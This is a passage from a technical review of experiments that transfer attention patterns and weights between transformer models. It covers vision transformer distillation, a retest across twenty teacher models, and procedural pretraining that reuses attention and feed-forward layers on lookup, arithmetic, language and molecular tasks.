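| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 32.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 91% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and so on) | 51.9 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 64% |
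| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 38.0 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the usual kind) | 72.4 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 88% |
| COCO object detection | 39.1 | 46.3 | – | 43.6 | 63% |

On iNaturalist, distillation still gained 10 to 20 points over training from scratch but remained four to seven behind fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned and distilled models were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the distilled model did worse than the fine-tuned one on all four unusual ImageNet sets, by 0.5 points on V2 and by 2.2 to 2.8 on the others. Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained features help a model cope with unfamiliar images even when they make no difference on familiar ones.

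Ponnock found a similar deficit in the small models and traced much of it to stopping training early. The comparison used each model's accuracy on the four unusual sets as a share of its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The three distilled runs were planned for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, but a rule ended them when accuracy on ordinary photographs levelled off, after 145, 220 and 290 epochs. The distilled students then trailed the fine-tuned models by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points. When the runs continued to 300 epochs, the deficits shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points.

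In the run Ponnock followed most closely, one of the main properties of the attention patterns, how much different patches attend to the same places, had settled within about 24 epochs, so the later gains must have come mostly from the rest of the student. This supports the view that copying the routing doesn't also copy the teacher's robust features, and that the student has to develop its own. The deficit in the larger models could still have a different cause. Their distilled student trained for 200 epochs, and nobody has yet shown that further training would close its gap.

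### The image content in a copied pattern

Pattern copying replaces the student's query and key weights with a complete second network, the teacher. The teacher computes new attention patterns for every image, using its own query, key, value and output weights and its feed-forward layers. The student's routing therefore doesn't depend on the student's weights, but it doesn't follow a constant table or a short rule either.

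Li and colleagues also tested constant tables. They averaged each teacher head's attention patterns over all images, much as PAPA does for text, and gave the student the same averages for every image. In three other versions, they averaged over the heads in a layer, over the layers, or over the query tokens.

| Patterns given to the student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Computed for each image | 85.1 |
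| Averaged over layers | 82.7 |
| Averaged over heads | 82.2 |
| Averaged over attending tokens, so that all patches draw on the same mixture | 79.9 |
| Averaged over images | 79.7 |

With constant tables, the student did 3.6 points better than the student in the copying experiments that received no patterns, and 7.0 points better than the one with a random teacher. An average pattern therefore provides about 40% of the 9.0 points gained from patterns computed for each image, and the rest of that gain depends on the particular image.

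Because of that dependence, the patterns can carry information about what is in an image to the student. In one example from Li and colleagues, the teacher's patterns separate an object from the branch and background around it. Suppose a student's value vectors contained only the positions of the patches, not their colours. If the teacher attended mainly to the patches that show a bird, the student would still receive a summary of those patches' positions, and so some information about the bird's position and outline. A student could be trained on copied patterns without access to the pixels to measure how much information the patterns carry by themselves. Without that control, the results can't separate the benefit of good routing from the benefit of what the teacher has already recognised.

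Attention distillation avoids part of this problem because, once trained, the student gets no information from the teacher and computes its attention patterns from the image with its own query and key weights. Those weights have learned to produce content-dependent patterns, so this result isn't evidence for templates either.

Both methods train the student's feed-forward layers, either with the teacher's attention patterns in place or while pulling the student's patterns towards them. The experiments therefore show that new feed-forward layers can learn to use another model's routing, but not whether existing layers already can. Li and colleagues came closer to that question in a preliminary test, where they gave the student a pretrained model's weights and then trained it with a teacher's patterns. They describe these runs as distillation, but the scores for students that started from random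 weights match their results for copying.

| Teacher | Student's starting weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Random | 85.1 |
| MAE | MAE | 85.4 |
| MAE | FLIP | 83.2 |
| FLIP | Random | 86.6 |
| FLIP | MAE | 84.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | Random | 82.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | MAE | 82.9 |

When the student's pretrained starting weights came from a different model than the teacher, they helped slightly in one case and lowered accuracy by about two points in the other two. Li and colleagues caution that they hadn't adapted the training recipe to pretrained students.

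## A retest of attention transfer on twenty vision models

Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment used teachers from only four pretraining methods. Qin and colleagues repeated it with 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Attention from seven families helped a new model learn, but attention from the other four made it worse than a model given no transferred attention.

### Eleven families of teacher

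Each student was a standard vision transformer of the same size as its teacher (Tiny, Small or Base) and started from random weights. Qin and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-1K for 20 epochs with three random seeds, using either copying or attention distillation. As a baseline, they trained the same student for 20 epochs without a teacher. This baseline reached 63.1% accuracy at the Small size and 69.0% at Base. They used the same training settings for every teacher. Most of these settings came from Li and colleagues, who had chosen them to make transfer work.

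| Family | Sizes | Pretraining | Images | Effect on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Tiny, Small, Base | Labels | ImageNet-1K | Helps |
| DINO | Small, Base | Self-distillation | ImageNet-1K | Helps |
| MoCo-v3 | Tiny, Small, Base | Contrastive | ImageNet-1K | Helps |
| MAE | Tiny, Base | Hidden patches | ImageNet-1K | Helps |
| iBOT | Small, Base | Self-distillation, hidden patches | ImageNet-1K | Helps |
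| SigLIP2 | Base | Contrastive, images with text | WebLI | Helps |
| SAM | Base | Outlining objects | SA-1B | Helps |
| DINOv2 | Small, Base | Self-distillation, hidden patches | LVD-142M | Hurts |
| DINOv2 with registers | Small, Base | As DINOv2, with extra tokens | LVD-142M | Hurts |
| CLIP | Base | Contrastive, images with text | WIT-400M | Hurts |
| BEiTv2 | Base | Hidden patches | ImageNet-1K | Hurts |

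In self-distillation, a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. In contrastive training, a network learns to give matching items similar vectors and mismatched items different ones. Registers are extra tokens that serve as attention sinks in place of ordinary patches.

Copying and distillation agreed in all 20 cases on whether a teacher helped or hurt. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six Small teachers. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.17.

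| Teacher | Copied | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |

Copying the Tiny DeiT model gave the largest gain among the 20 teachers, 13.9 points, and copying the Base version of DINOv2 with registers gave the largest loss, 5.1 points.

### Longer training and other images

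Qin and colleagues tested whether some students only needed longer training to benefit from their teachers' attention. They extended distillation to 100 epochs for two teachers that had helped and two that had hurt, all of size Small. Students of the two helpful teachers stayed above the baseline throughout, while students of the other two stayed below it. The results split the same way on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and on the four sets of unusual ImageNet pictures that Li and colleagues had used. The table gives the baseline's accuracy in per cent and the change with each teacher.

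| Test | Epochs | No transfer | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 20 | 63.1 | +12.4 | +12.0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 20 | 26.6 | +18.1 | +19.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 20 | 35.0 | +15.2 | +16.3 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 20 | 40.1 | +16.7 | +15.5 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 100 | 9.2 | +8.4 | +8.0 | −3.2 | −3.4 |
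| ImageNet-R | 100 | 35.9 | +6.4 | +6.9 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 100 | 22.1 | +7.6 | +7.3 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 100 | 63.9 | +5.5 | +6.0 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

On ImageNet-V2, which also contains ordinary photographs, the gains after 100 epochs were about half those on ImageNet after 20 epochs. This suggests that good attention helps partly by speeding up learning. The losses didn't shrink in the same way.

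### Layers, queries, keys and values

To find out where the harm arises, Qin and colleagues first transferred attention in only some layers, using the Small DINOv2 teacher. The student stayed below the baseline no matter how many layers they transferred or whether they started from the first layer or the last. Starting from the last layer did more harm, whereas Li and colleagues had found that the last layers' attention was the most useful with an MAE teacher.

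They then transferred queries, keys or values separately. The table gives the change in accuracy for two Small teachers.

| Transferred | DeiT, copied | DeiT, distilled | DINOv2, copied | DINOv2, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | +15.0 | +13.9 | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| Keys | +15.6 | +13.6 | −5.7 | −4.4 |
| Values | +15.3 | +14.9 | −15.9 | −8.3 |
| Full attention | +12.2 | +12.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

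The results suggest that the problem lies in the attention part of the model as a whole, including the content it carries. Qin and colleagues attribute it to routing, but values aren't part of routing. DINOv2's values did by far the most harm, and DeiT's values helped about as much as its queries or keys.

### Loading attention weights or feed-forward weights

Qin and colleagues also compared the attention part with the feed-forward part. They loaded a teacher's weights into one part, both parts or neither part of a standard student, then trained all the student's weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change in brackets.

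| Weights loaded | DeiT, Small | DINOv2, Small | CLIP, Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Attention | 71.7 (+5.7) | 63.7 (−1.6) | 69.4 (−0.9) |
| Feed-forward | 77.7 (+11.7) | 69.2 (+3.9) | 74.7 (+4.4) |
| Both | 79.3 (+13.3) | 71.0 (+5.7) | 80.1 (+9.8) |

The feed-forward weights helped more than the attention weights for every teacher. Even with DeiT, whose attention transfers well, the feed-forward weights alone gave 88% of the gain from loading both, while the attention weights alone gave 43%. This may be partly because the feed-forward part of a standard vision transformer has about twice as many weights as the attention part.

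Li and colleagues called attention patterns "the key factor behind much of the effectiveness of pre-training". The table doesn't directly contradict this, because loading a teacher's attention weights doesn't give the student the teacher's patterns. Those weights fit the teacher's residual stream, but the student's other weights are random and produce a different one. Distilling DeiT's patterns gained 12.4 points, more than twice as much as loading its attention weights, although the two experiments had slightly different baselines.

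But the table weakens the idea that pretraining mainly teaches routing. A student can get most of the benefit from either DeiT's attention patterns or its feed-forward weights alone, so success with one doesn't show that the other is unimportant. DeiT is also a special case because it learned from ImageNet's labels, so its feed-forward layers already contained features for the task used in the test.

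Attention weights from DINOv2 and CLIP lowered accuracy when the student's feed-forward layers were random. When the student also had the teacher's feed-forward layers, they raised accuracy from 69.2% to 71.0% with DINOv2 and from 74.7% to 80.1% with CLIP. A standard student can therefore use these attention weights if the feed-forward layers around them produce a compatible encoding. The losses with random feed-forward layers are small enough to treat with caution. The first two columns both start with a random Small student, so their baselines should match, but they differ by 0.7 points.

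The same group got a similar result in a later study with much longer training. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) loaded weights from ordinary vision transformers into linear ones, which replace the softmax with a formula that needs less computation, so the same queries and keys produce different attention patterns. If a query is 1 and two keys are 3 and 1, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but one of the linear formulas gives 0.75 and 0.25. Loading DeiT's attention weights into four such designs changed ImageNet accuracy by +0.2 to −1.2 points compared with random weights. Copying the feed-forward weights gave most of the benefit of pretraining. Distilling attention also worked, but only when the student matched the output of the teacher's attention rather than its patterns.

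### Three components that the student lacks

Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in design. The teachers in the four failing families have components that the standard student lacks:

- LayerScale, in DINOv2 and BEiTv2, multiplies each number in a layer's output by its own trained factor before adding the output to the residual stream.
- CLIP has an extra normalisation, which rescales every token's vector before the first layer.
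- Relative position bias, in BEiTv2, adds a trained number to each attention score, depending on where the two patches are relative to each other.

Suppose a patch gives two other patches the same score, so each gets half of its attention. If the bias adds ln 3 to the nearer one's score, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A student without the bias would have to produce this difference through its queries and keys.

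The hypothesis is that a teacher's attention works only in the setting where the teacher learned it. To test this, Qin and colleagues gave the student the components it was missing, with random starting values so that these components carried no knowledge from the teacher. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the same type of student trained without transfer.

| Teacher | Method | Standard student | Student with the teacher's components |
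|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Small | Copied | −3.2 | +13.7 |
| DINOv2, Small | Distilled | −1.5 | +10.2 |
| DINOv2, Base | Distilled | −2.3 | +9.5 |
| BEiTv2, Base | Copied | −4.5 | +17.9 |
| BEiTv2, Base | Distilled | −1.7 | +10.2 |

Transfer from CLIP and DINOv2 with registers also changed from harmful to helpful with both methods. For BEiTv2, the student needed both LayerScale and the position bias. With copying, it was still 2.1 points below the baseline with only LayerScale and 1.3 points below with only the position bias.

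When Qin and colleagues trained the altered students from scratch, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.1% with DINOv2's component, from 69.0% to 66.7% with CLIP's and from 69.0% to 66.3% with BEiTv2's. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the rescue, that the components make a better model by themselves. It also means that the gains in the last column are measured from a lower baseline. Compared with a standard student trained from scratch, the gains for the Small DINOv2 teacher are still large, at 10.7 and 7.2 points.

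The BEiTv2 result is surprisingly good, with a gain of 17.9 points over 66.3% giving 84.2% after only 20 epochs. Li and colleagues got 83.6% by fine-tuning all the weights of an MAE model of the same size. BEiTv2 may be a better teacher than MAE, but a result this high is worth checking independently.

### How the missing components could matter

Qin and colleagues looked for the mechanism by measuring how much distilled students' attention patterns differed from their teachers'. Standard students matched their teachers almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. Students with the teacher's components stayed close in every layer.

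The mismatch in the last layers can't explain all of the loss of accuracy. When the Small DINOv2 teacher supervised only the first nine of twelve layers, which a standard student can match well, accuracy was still 3.2 points below the baseline. The mismatch in the last layers may be a sign that the student is training poorly rather than the cause of its low accuracy.

LayerScale also shows that "mismatch" can't always mean that the student is unable to do what the teacher does. Write D for the table with a layer's LayerScale factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A head's output in the teacher is then

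(A V W_O) D = A V (W_O D)

A standard student could get exactly the same result by learning W_O D as its output weights, and the second matrix of the feed-forward layer can absorb the factors in the same way. So for DINOv2, the rescue under distillation must come from making a good solution easier to find in training. The other two components are harder to absorb into neighbouring weights.

Another control would be to add LayerScale to a student taught by DeiT, which has no LayerScale. If DeiT's attention then became less useful, this would support the idea that teacher and student have to match. If it became more useful, LayerScale might help students learn from any teacher.

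Qin and colleagues partly answer this by also training students to match a teacher's internal vectors. With the Base DINOv2 teacher, a standard student gained 1.7 points and one with LayerScale gained 5.1. If LayerScale lowered the baseline by about three points, as it did in the Small size, most of that difference comes from the lower baseline. With attention distillation, the standard student lost 2.3 points and the one with LayerScale gained 9.5. This difference is much larger, so LayerScale seems to help particularly with attention.

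### Other explanations

A poor choice of distillation loss doesn't seem to explain why the two types of DINOv2 are harmful as teachers. Qin and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the distance between attention patterns and varied the weight λ of the distillation loss. With all four, a larger λ made DeiT and DINO more helpful and both types of DINOv2 more harmful.

They also looked for a property of the teachers' pretraining that would predict the split, and found a counterexample to each one:

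- DINO uses self-distillation like DINOv2, SigLIP2 learns from images and text like CLIP, and MAE reconstructs hidden patches like BEiTv2, but all three help.
- SAM helps although it learned from images outside ImageNet, while BEiTv2 hurts although it learned from ImageNet.
- DINOv2 has strong attention sinks, but so does DeiT.
- DINOv2 normally uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which had to be adapted to 16 by 16. CLIP needed no such change and still failed.

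The quality of the attention patterns doesn't predict which teachers help either. Qin and colleagues used the last layer's attention to draw boxes around the objects in 2,000 images and compared them with the correct boxes. The two helpful teachers, DINO and DeiT, had the highest and lowest scores, at 79.9% and 51.6%. DINOv2 scored 69.8% and CLIP scored 68.9%.

Finally, they tried to repair the last three layers without changing the student's design. With the Small DINOv2 teacher, they replaced those layers' patterns with one from an earlier layer. Copying then beat the baseline by 0.8 points, far less than the 13.7 points gained with LayerScale, and distillation fell to 5.4 points below the baseline. When they instead made the distillation loss in the last three layers ten times as strong, accuracy was 8.6 points below the baseline, compared with 1.5 points under ordinary distillation.

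Counterexamples can rule out a single cause shared by all four families, but the families could fail for different reasons or because of combinations of properties. For example, adapting the patch size could contribute to DINOv2's failure even though it can't explain CLIP's. Qin and colleagues describe a better test but leave it for future work. The test is to pretrain two teachers with the same data and method, one with the special components and one without. If their hypothesis is right, a standard student could use only the attention of the teacher without those components.

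### Copied patterns or copied weights

The two groups seem to mean different things by copying. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher processed every image and the student used the resulting patterns. Qin and colleagues define attention copy as placing the teacher's attention weights in the student and freezing them. The student would then compute its own patterns, which could differ greatly from the teacher's.

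Their appendix doesn't make clear whether they copied attention patterns or weights. It refers to students with and without LayerScale as having "the same teacher maps", which would be true only if they had copied patterns. But the BEiTv2 results suggest that they copied weights. A copied pattern already includes the effect of the teacher's position bias, and a student that receives finished patterns has no scores to add a bias to. Adding the bias should therefore have changed nothing, yet it reduced the loss from 4.5 to 1.3 points, so the student must have computed at least part of its patterns itself. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* also describes the earlier experiments as copying weights, which is wrong for those by Li and colleagues.

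If the students received weights, the copying results don't test whether the teachers' patterns would have worked. Attention weights that depend on a position bias or an extra normalisation will probably give poor patterns without it. The evidence against transferring patterns from these families would then come from distillation, which means the same thing in both studies. Distillation did less harm than copying, with known ImageNet losses of 0.9 to 2.3 points after 20 epochs for BEiTv2 and for DINOv2 with and without registers.

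The short training also makes the successes hard to compare. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with copying and 200 with distillation, and compared the results with fully trained models. Copying from MoCo-v3 and DINO failed by that standard but counts as a success in the retest. With the Base MAE teacher, distillation beat training from scratch by 0.9 points at full length but by 8.1 points after 20 epochs.

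A gain after 20 epochs therefore shows mostly that a student learns faster with a teacher's attention, and may be a poor guide to the student's eventual performance. The same applies to the rescue, which also used 20 epochs. The evidence for the failures is stronger, because they persisted for 100 epochs in the two families that Qin and colleagues tested for that long.

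## Attention layers trained on synthetic procedures and reused with new feed-forward layers

Qin and colleagues loaded attention and feed-forward weights from the same teacher into new vision models. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead built a model with attention layers from one trained transformer and feed-forward layers from another. Both source models were very small and were trained only on sequences generated by simple rules.

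### Training on rules before training on a task

In procedural pretraining, a model first trains on sequences that a short program generates, then on the data it is meant for. The early sequences have no meaning, so the model can learn only the rule behind them. These are the rules in the 2025 experiments:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets | ( [ { } ] ) |
| Crossing brackets | ( [ { ] ) } |
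| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Removing repeats | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Stack | 1 2 3 pop → 2 1 |
| Rule 110 | 0 0 0 1 0 → 0 0 1 1 0 |

In the stack rule, each number goes on top of a pile, "pop" removes the top one, and the model lists the remaining numbers from the top down. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones gets a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a longer study from the same group, added more rules, including reversing a sequence and deleting a chosen token from it.

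For most tests, the model had two layers with four heads each and used vectors of 16 numbers. If its proportions follow GPT-2's, the two layers contain about 6,000 weights in total. It trained on one rule for up to a million steps, then on a new task for 10,000 steps of 1,000 examples each. The main tasks were looking up a value in a list of 30 key-value pairs, adding five-digit numbers, adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, and sorting ten numbers. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

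### Keeping one part of the model

To find out which part of the model held the benefit, Shinnick and colleagues started the second stage in three ways:

- Whole-model transfer keeps the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the embeddings, which are the vectors for tokens and positions.
- Attention-only transfer keeps the attention layers and starts everything else at random.
- Feed-forward-only transfer keeps the feed-forward layers and starts everything else at random.

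All the weights, including the transferred ones, then train on the new task. This is attention-weight copying, so the new model computes its own attention patterns, which can change as it trains. The transferred layers also include value and output weights, so a gain from attention-only transfer may not come from routing.

The lookup task gave the most striking results. The table gives the accuracy from both studies in per cent. A model with no pretraining scored 11.3%.

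| Rule learned first | Whole model | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Reversal | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Deletion | 52.6 | 91.8 | 8.4 |
| Removing repeats | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Crossing brackets, 16 types | 18.6 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Attention from the copying model raised lookup accuracy by 88 points, although the two tasks share no data. They need similar routing, since an induction head can both copy a sequence and fetch the value that follows a key. The small model is evidently large enough for lookup, but it didn't learn this routing in 10,000 steps from a random start.

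Shinnick and colleagues conclude from the low whole-model scores that the feed-forward layers had learned things specific to the first rule that interfered with the new task. The embeddings are another possible cause. Where the rule and the task used different symbols, whole-model transfer started every token of the new task at the same vector, the average of the trained ones, whereas attention-only transfer started each token at its own random vector. A model that can't tell tokens apart at first might well be slower to learn a lookup. Transferring both the attention and feed-forward layers but giving each token its own random vector would distinguish between the two explanations.

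By contrast, the model trained on nested brackets did well only when transferred whole. Its feed-forward layers may have been necessary, but its position vectors could also have helped. Shinnick and colleagues kept a model's position vectors when its earlier training sequences were long enough for the new task. The lookup lists have 61 tokens, while the bracket sequences had 128 and the copying sequences had at most about 41.

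For some rules, transferring only the attention layers also gave the best results on two other tasks. With attention layers from the model that had learned to remove repeats, accuracy on ordinary addition was 81.1%, compared with 53.4% for transferring the whole model and 59.1% without pretraining. On sorting, the same attention layers gave 98.1%, compared with 93.5% for the whole model and 82.7% without pretraining. But transferring whole models trained on nested brackets gave higher accuracy still, with 87.8% on addition and 98.7% on sorting.

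### Reversed addition

Writing numbers backwards makes addition easier for a language model because it can start with the units and carry as it goes. To add 27 and 15, the model reads 7 2 and 5 1. It adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. The result, 2 4, is 42 backwards. On this task, a model with no pretraining scored 76.4%.

| Rule learned first | Whole model | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
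|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 91.1 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Crossing brackets, 8 types | 90.1 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 83.5 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
| Reversal | 46.8 | 44.6 | 75.8 |
| Removing repeats | 44.6 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Copying | 42.7 | 45.2 | 71.7 |
| Stack | 34.9 | 42.1 | 74.4 |

Reversed addition differs from the other tasks in that attention layers trained on most rules hurt performance. Shinnick and colleagues call it an exception because attention was usually the worst part to transfer, but the feed-forward layers alone never beat a random start on reversed addition, lookup or sorting, and their best gain on ordinary addition was within the variation between runs. Dong and colleagues' models learned ten-digit addition perfectly with random constant attention patterns, so addition doesn't require looking up tokens by content. Attention layers that had learned to match tokens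 by content may have given the model unsuitable initial routing.

### Attention from one model, feed-forward layers from another

For the combined model, Shinnick and colleagues took attention layers from a model that had learned to remove repeats and feed-forward layers from one that had learned Rule 110. Six rules allow 30 such combinations of two different sources, and they report only this one. Jiang and colleagues say they chose the pair because the two models had complementary strengths. The combined model then trained on each task for the usual 10,000 steps, with all weights trainable. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

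| Starting weights | Lookup | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Repeats: whole model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 52.6 |
| Repeats: attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Rule 110: whole model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Rule 110: feed-forward only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
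| Repeats attention with Rule 110 feed-forward | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

The combined model performs best on average and is not very weak on any task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the effects of different rules are additive and that builders can assemble a model from the most useful components.

The scores support the narrower conclusion that the feed-forward layers from Rule 110 seem to have prevented the harm that the attention layers did by themselves, but may have contributed no skill at addition. The combined model averaged 8.7 points more than the repeats model's attention layers alone, and about four fifths of that gain came from reversed addition. The combined model scored 82.9% on that task, which isn't measurably better than the 76.4% from a random start, because the standard deviations between runs were 17 and 23 points.

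The gain on lookup is also uncertain. The attention layers alone averaged 88.9% with a standard deviation of 27.1, about what nine runs at 97.5% and one failed run would give. A typical run with attention alone may therefore have done slightly better than the combined model, whose ten runs were all close to 94%.

Two simple controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first would pair the same attention layers with shuffled feed-forward weights from Rule 110, to test whether what the feed-forward layers had learned made any difference. The second would pair the attention layers with the feed-forward layers they were trained with, again using random embeddings. If that model did as well, taking the feed-forward layers from Rule 110 would have added nothing.

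The experiment also can't show whether the two parts work together before further training, because every score was measured after it. Separately trained models generally encode information in differently rotated residual streams, so the feed-forward layers probably couldn't use the attention layers' output at first. Ten million examples are plenty for 6,000 weights to adapt to each other. The starting weights still mattered, though, since the same training from a random start left lookup at 11.3%.

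### Learned structure or a better starting scale

Pretraining changes the size of a model's weights, which can make later training easier even if the model has learned nothing useful. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues took the best transferred model for each task and shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. The table gives accuracy after training on the task. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of the gain over a random start that remained after shuffling.

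| Task | Random start | Transferred | Transferred and shuffled | Gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 47% |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 72% |
| Predicting words in children's stories | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 64% |

Lookup is the only row that uses attention-only transfer, and nearly all of its gain depended on learned structure. For sorting and word prediction, the scale of the weights could account for most of the gain. Reversed addition is hard to judge because the runs varied so much. Small random changes to the weights lowered its score to 74.0%, but larger ones raised it to 91.0%, slightly above the unaltered model. The combined model scored 82.9% on this task, no higher than the shuffled model, so the scale of the weights might be enough to explain that score.

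Jiang and colleagues also tested shuffling the training data instead of the weights. They took the best rule for each task and shuffled the tokens within each sequence. Pretraining on these sequences gave no benefit on the four tasks in the table above that don't involve stories, so the benefit on those tasks depended on token order.

Jiang and colleagues then examined individual heads in a model that had learned the stack rule and then lookup. Five of its eight heads had an attention entropy of about 0.8, and the other three about 3.0. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about two tokens and about 20 tokens, respectively. Transferring only the three lowest-entropy heads worked at least as well as transferring all eight, while transferring the three highest-entropy heads worked no better than a random start. The researchers identified these heads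 after the second stage of training, so they may have picked heads that had already proved useful.

Sharp attention didn't help by itself. A model trained from a random start, with three of its heads pushed towards an entropy of 0.8, did much worse on lookup than the model with transferred heads. This suggests that what the heads attended to mattered as well as how narrowly they attended.

### Language, code and images

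Jiang and colleagues repeated the selective transfer with a model the size of GPT-2-small and ordinary training data. This time they gave the tokens random vectors in every condition, which removes one of the problems with the earlier comparison. Attention-only transfer worked best for Java code without comments, and feed-forward-only transfer worked best for natural language. For code with comments and for math word problems, transferring both parts worked best overall.

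After pretraining on a few million procedural tokens, a model that kept all its layers needed 55% of the usual web text to match the perplexity of one without this pretraining, while a model that kept only the feed-forward layers needed 42%. The procedural rules contain no facts about the world, and Jiang and colleagues can't yet explain what the feed-forward layers learned from them that helped with language. Transferring the whole model still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, lowering perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3, but they didn't test the attention and feed-forward layers separately at that size.

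Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, got the opposite result for language. Their training sequences show a grid of coloured cells changing over time. A different small random network sets the rule for each sequence, and the model has to work out that rule from the earlier steps. After this training, the researchers reset parts of the model to random values before training it on language or code. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm on both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward and normalisation weights made the model worse on web text and hardly affected it on code.

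Lee and colleagues also counted heads that match a token with its earlier occurrence, which is part of what an induction head does. Models trained on the automata had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random weights. This supports the idea that training on rules without any words can teach a model to look up earlier tokens.

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) describes models pretrained on the classification data itself rather than on synthetic rules. Most of the benefit came from the pretrained attention weights, and little or none came from the feed-forward weights. However, the model came close to the full benefit only when it also kept the pretrained embeddings and normalisation weights. This may be because attention layers work best with the encoding they were trained on.

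In vision, attention and feed-forward layers contributed about equally to the benefit of pretraining on a synthetic procedure. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, trained vision transformers on nested brackets before showing them any pictures. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from 68.5% to 72.0%. Accuracy fell to 70.6% when they shuffled the attention weights before training on the photographs, and to 70.7% when they shuffled the feed-forward weights instead. The value of transferred attention depends heavily on the later task. Copying had produced some of the best attention layers for lookup, but pretraining on copied sequences lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 66.4%.

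### Predicting the properties of molecules

In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a 12-layer model that reads molecules as strings of characters. They tested five procedures: reversal, nested brackets, crossing brackets, cellular automata and shortest paths. In the shortest-paths procedure, the model reads a description of a random network of points and fills in the distances from one marked point to the others.

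A test on about 4,000 molecules compared the parts by how well the model predicted lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. For reversal and both kinds of brackets, transferring only the attention layers reduced the prediction error at least as much as transferring all the layers. Transferring only the feed-forward layers lost most of the benefit and sometimes increased the error. For shortest paths, the full benefit required both parts. Cellular automata gave no significant benefit, whichever layers were transferred.

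These comparisons are cleaner than those in the 2025 study because Friedemann and colleagues kept the token vectors random and fixed while the model learned the rule, and never transferred trained vectors. But the model's proportions may favour attention. Its feed-forward layers are as wide as its residual stream, whereas GPT-2's are four times as wide, so the attention part has about twice as many weights as the feed-forward part. This ratio was reversed in the vision models that Qin and colleagues tested, where feed-forward weights helped more. The molecular model also uses a form of linear attention instead of softmax attention, and each comparison uses one pretrained model and three later training runs.

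Longer pretraining on the rules eventually did harm. With 128 types of nested brackets, 6,000 steps of pretraining lowered the later error by 9.6% compared with a random start, but 24,000 steps raised it by 13.3%. The harm at the longest training times may be greater than reported, because Friedemann and colleagues left out a few runs that had failed completely. When they transferred only the attention layers, the benefit from both kinds of brackets no longer disappeared with longer training, and the benefit from reversal and shortest paths shrank more slowly. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from feed-forward layers that have become too specialised in the rule.

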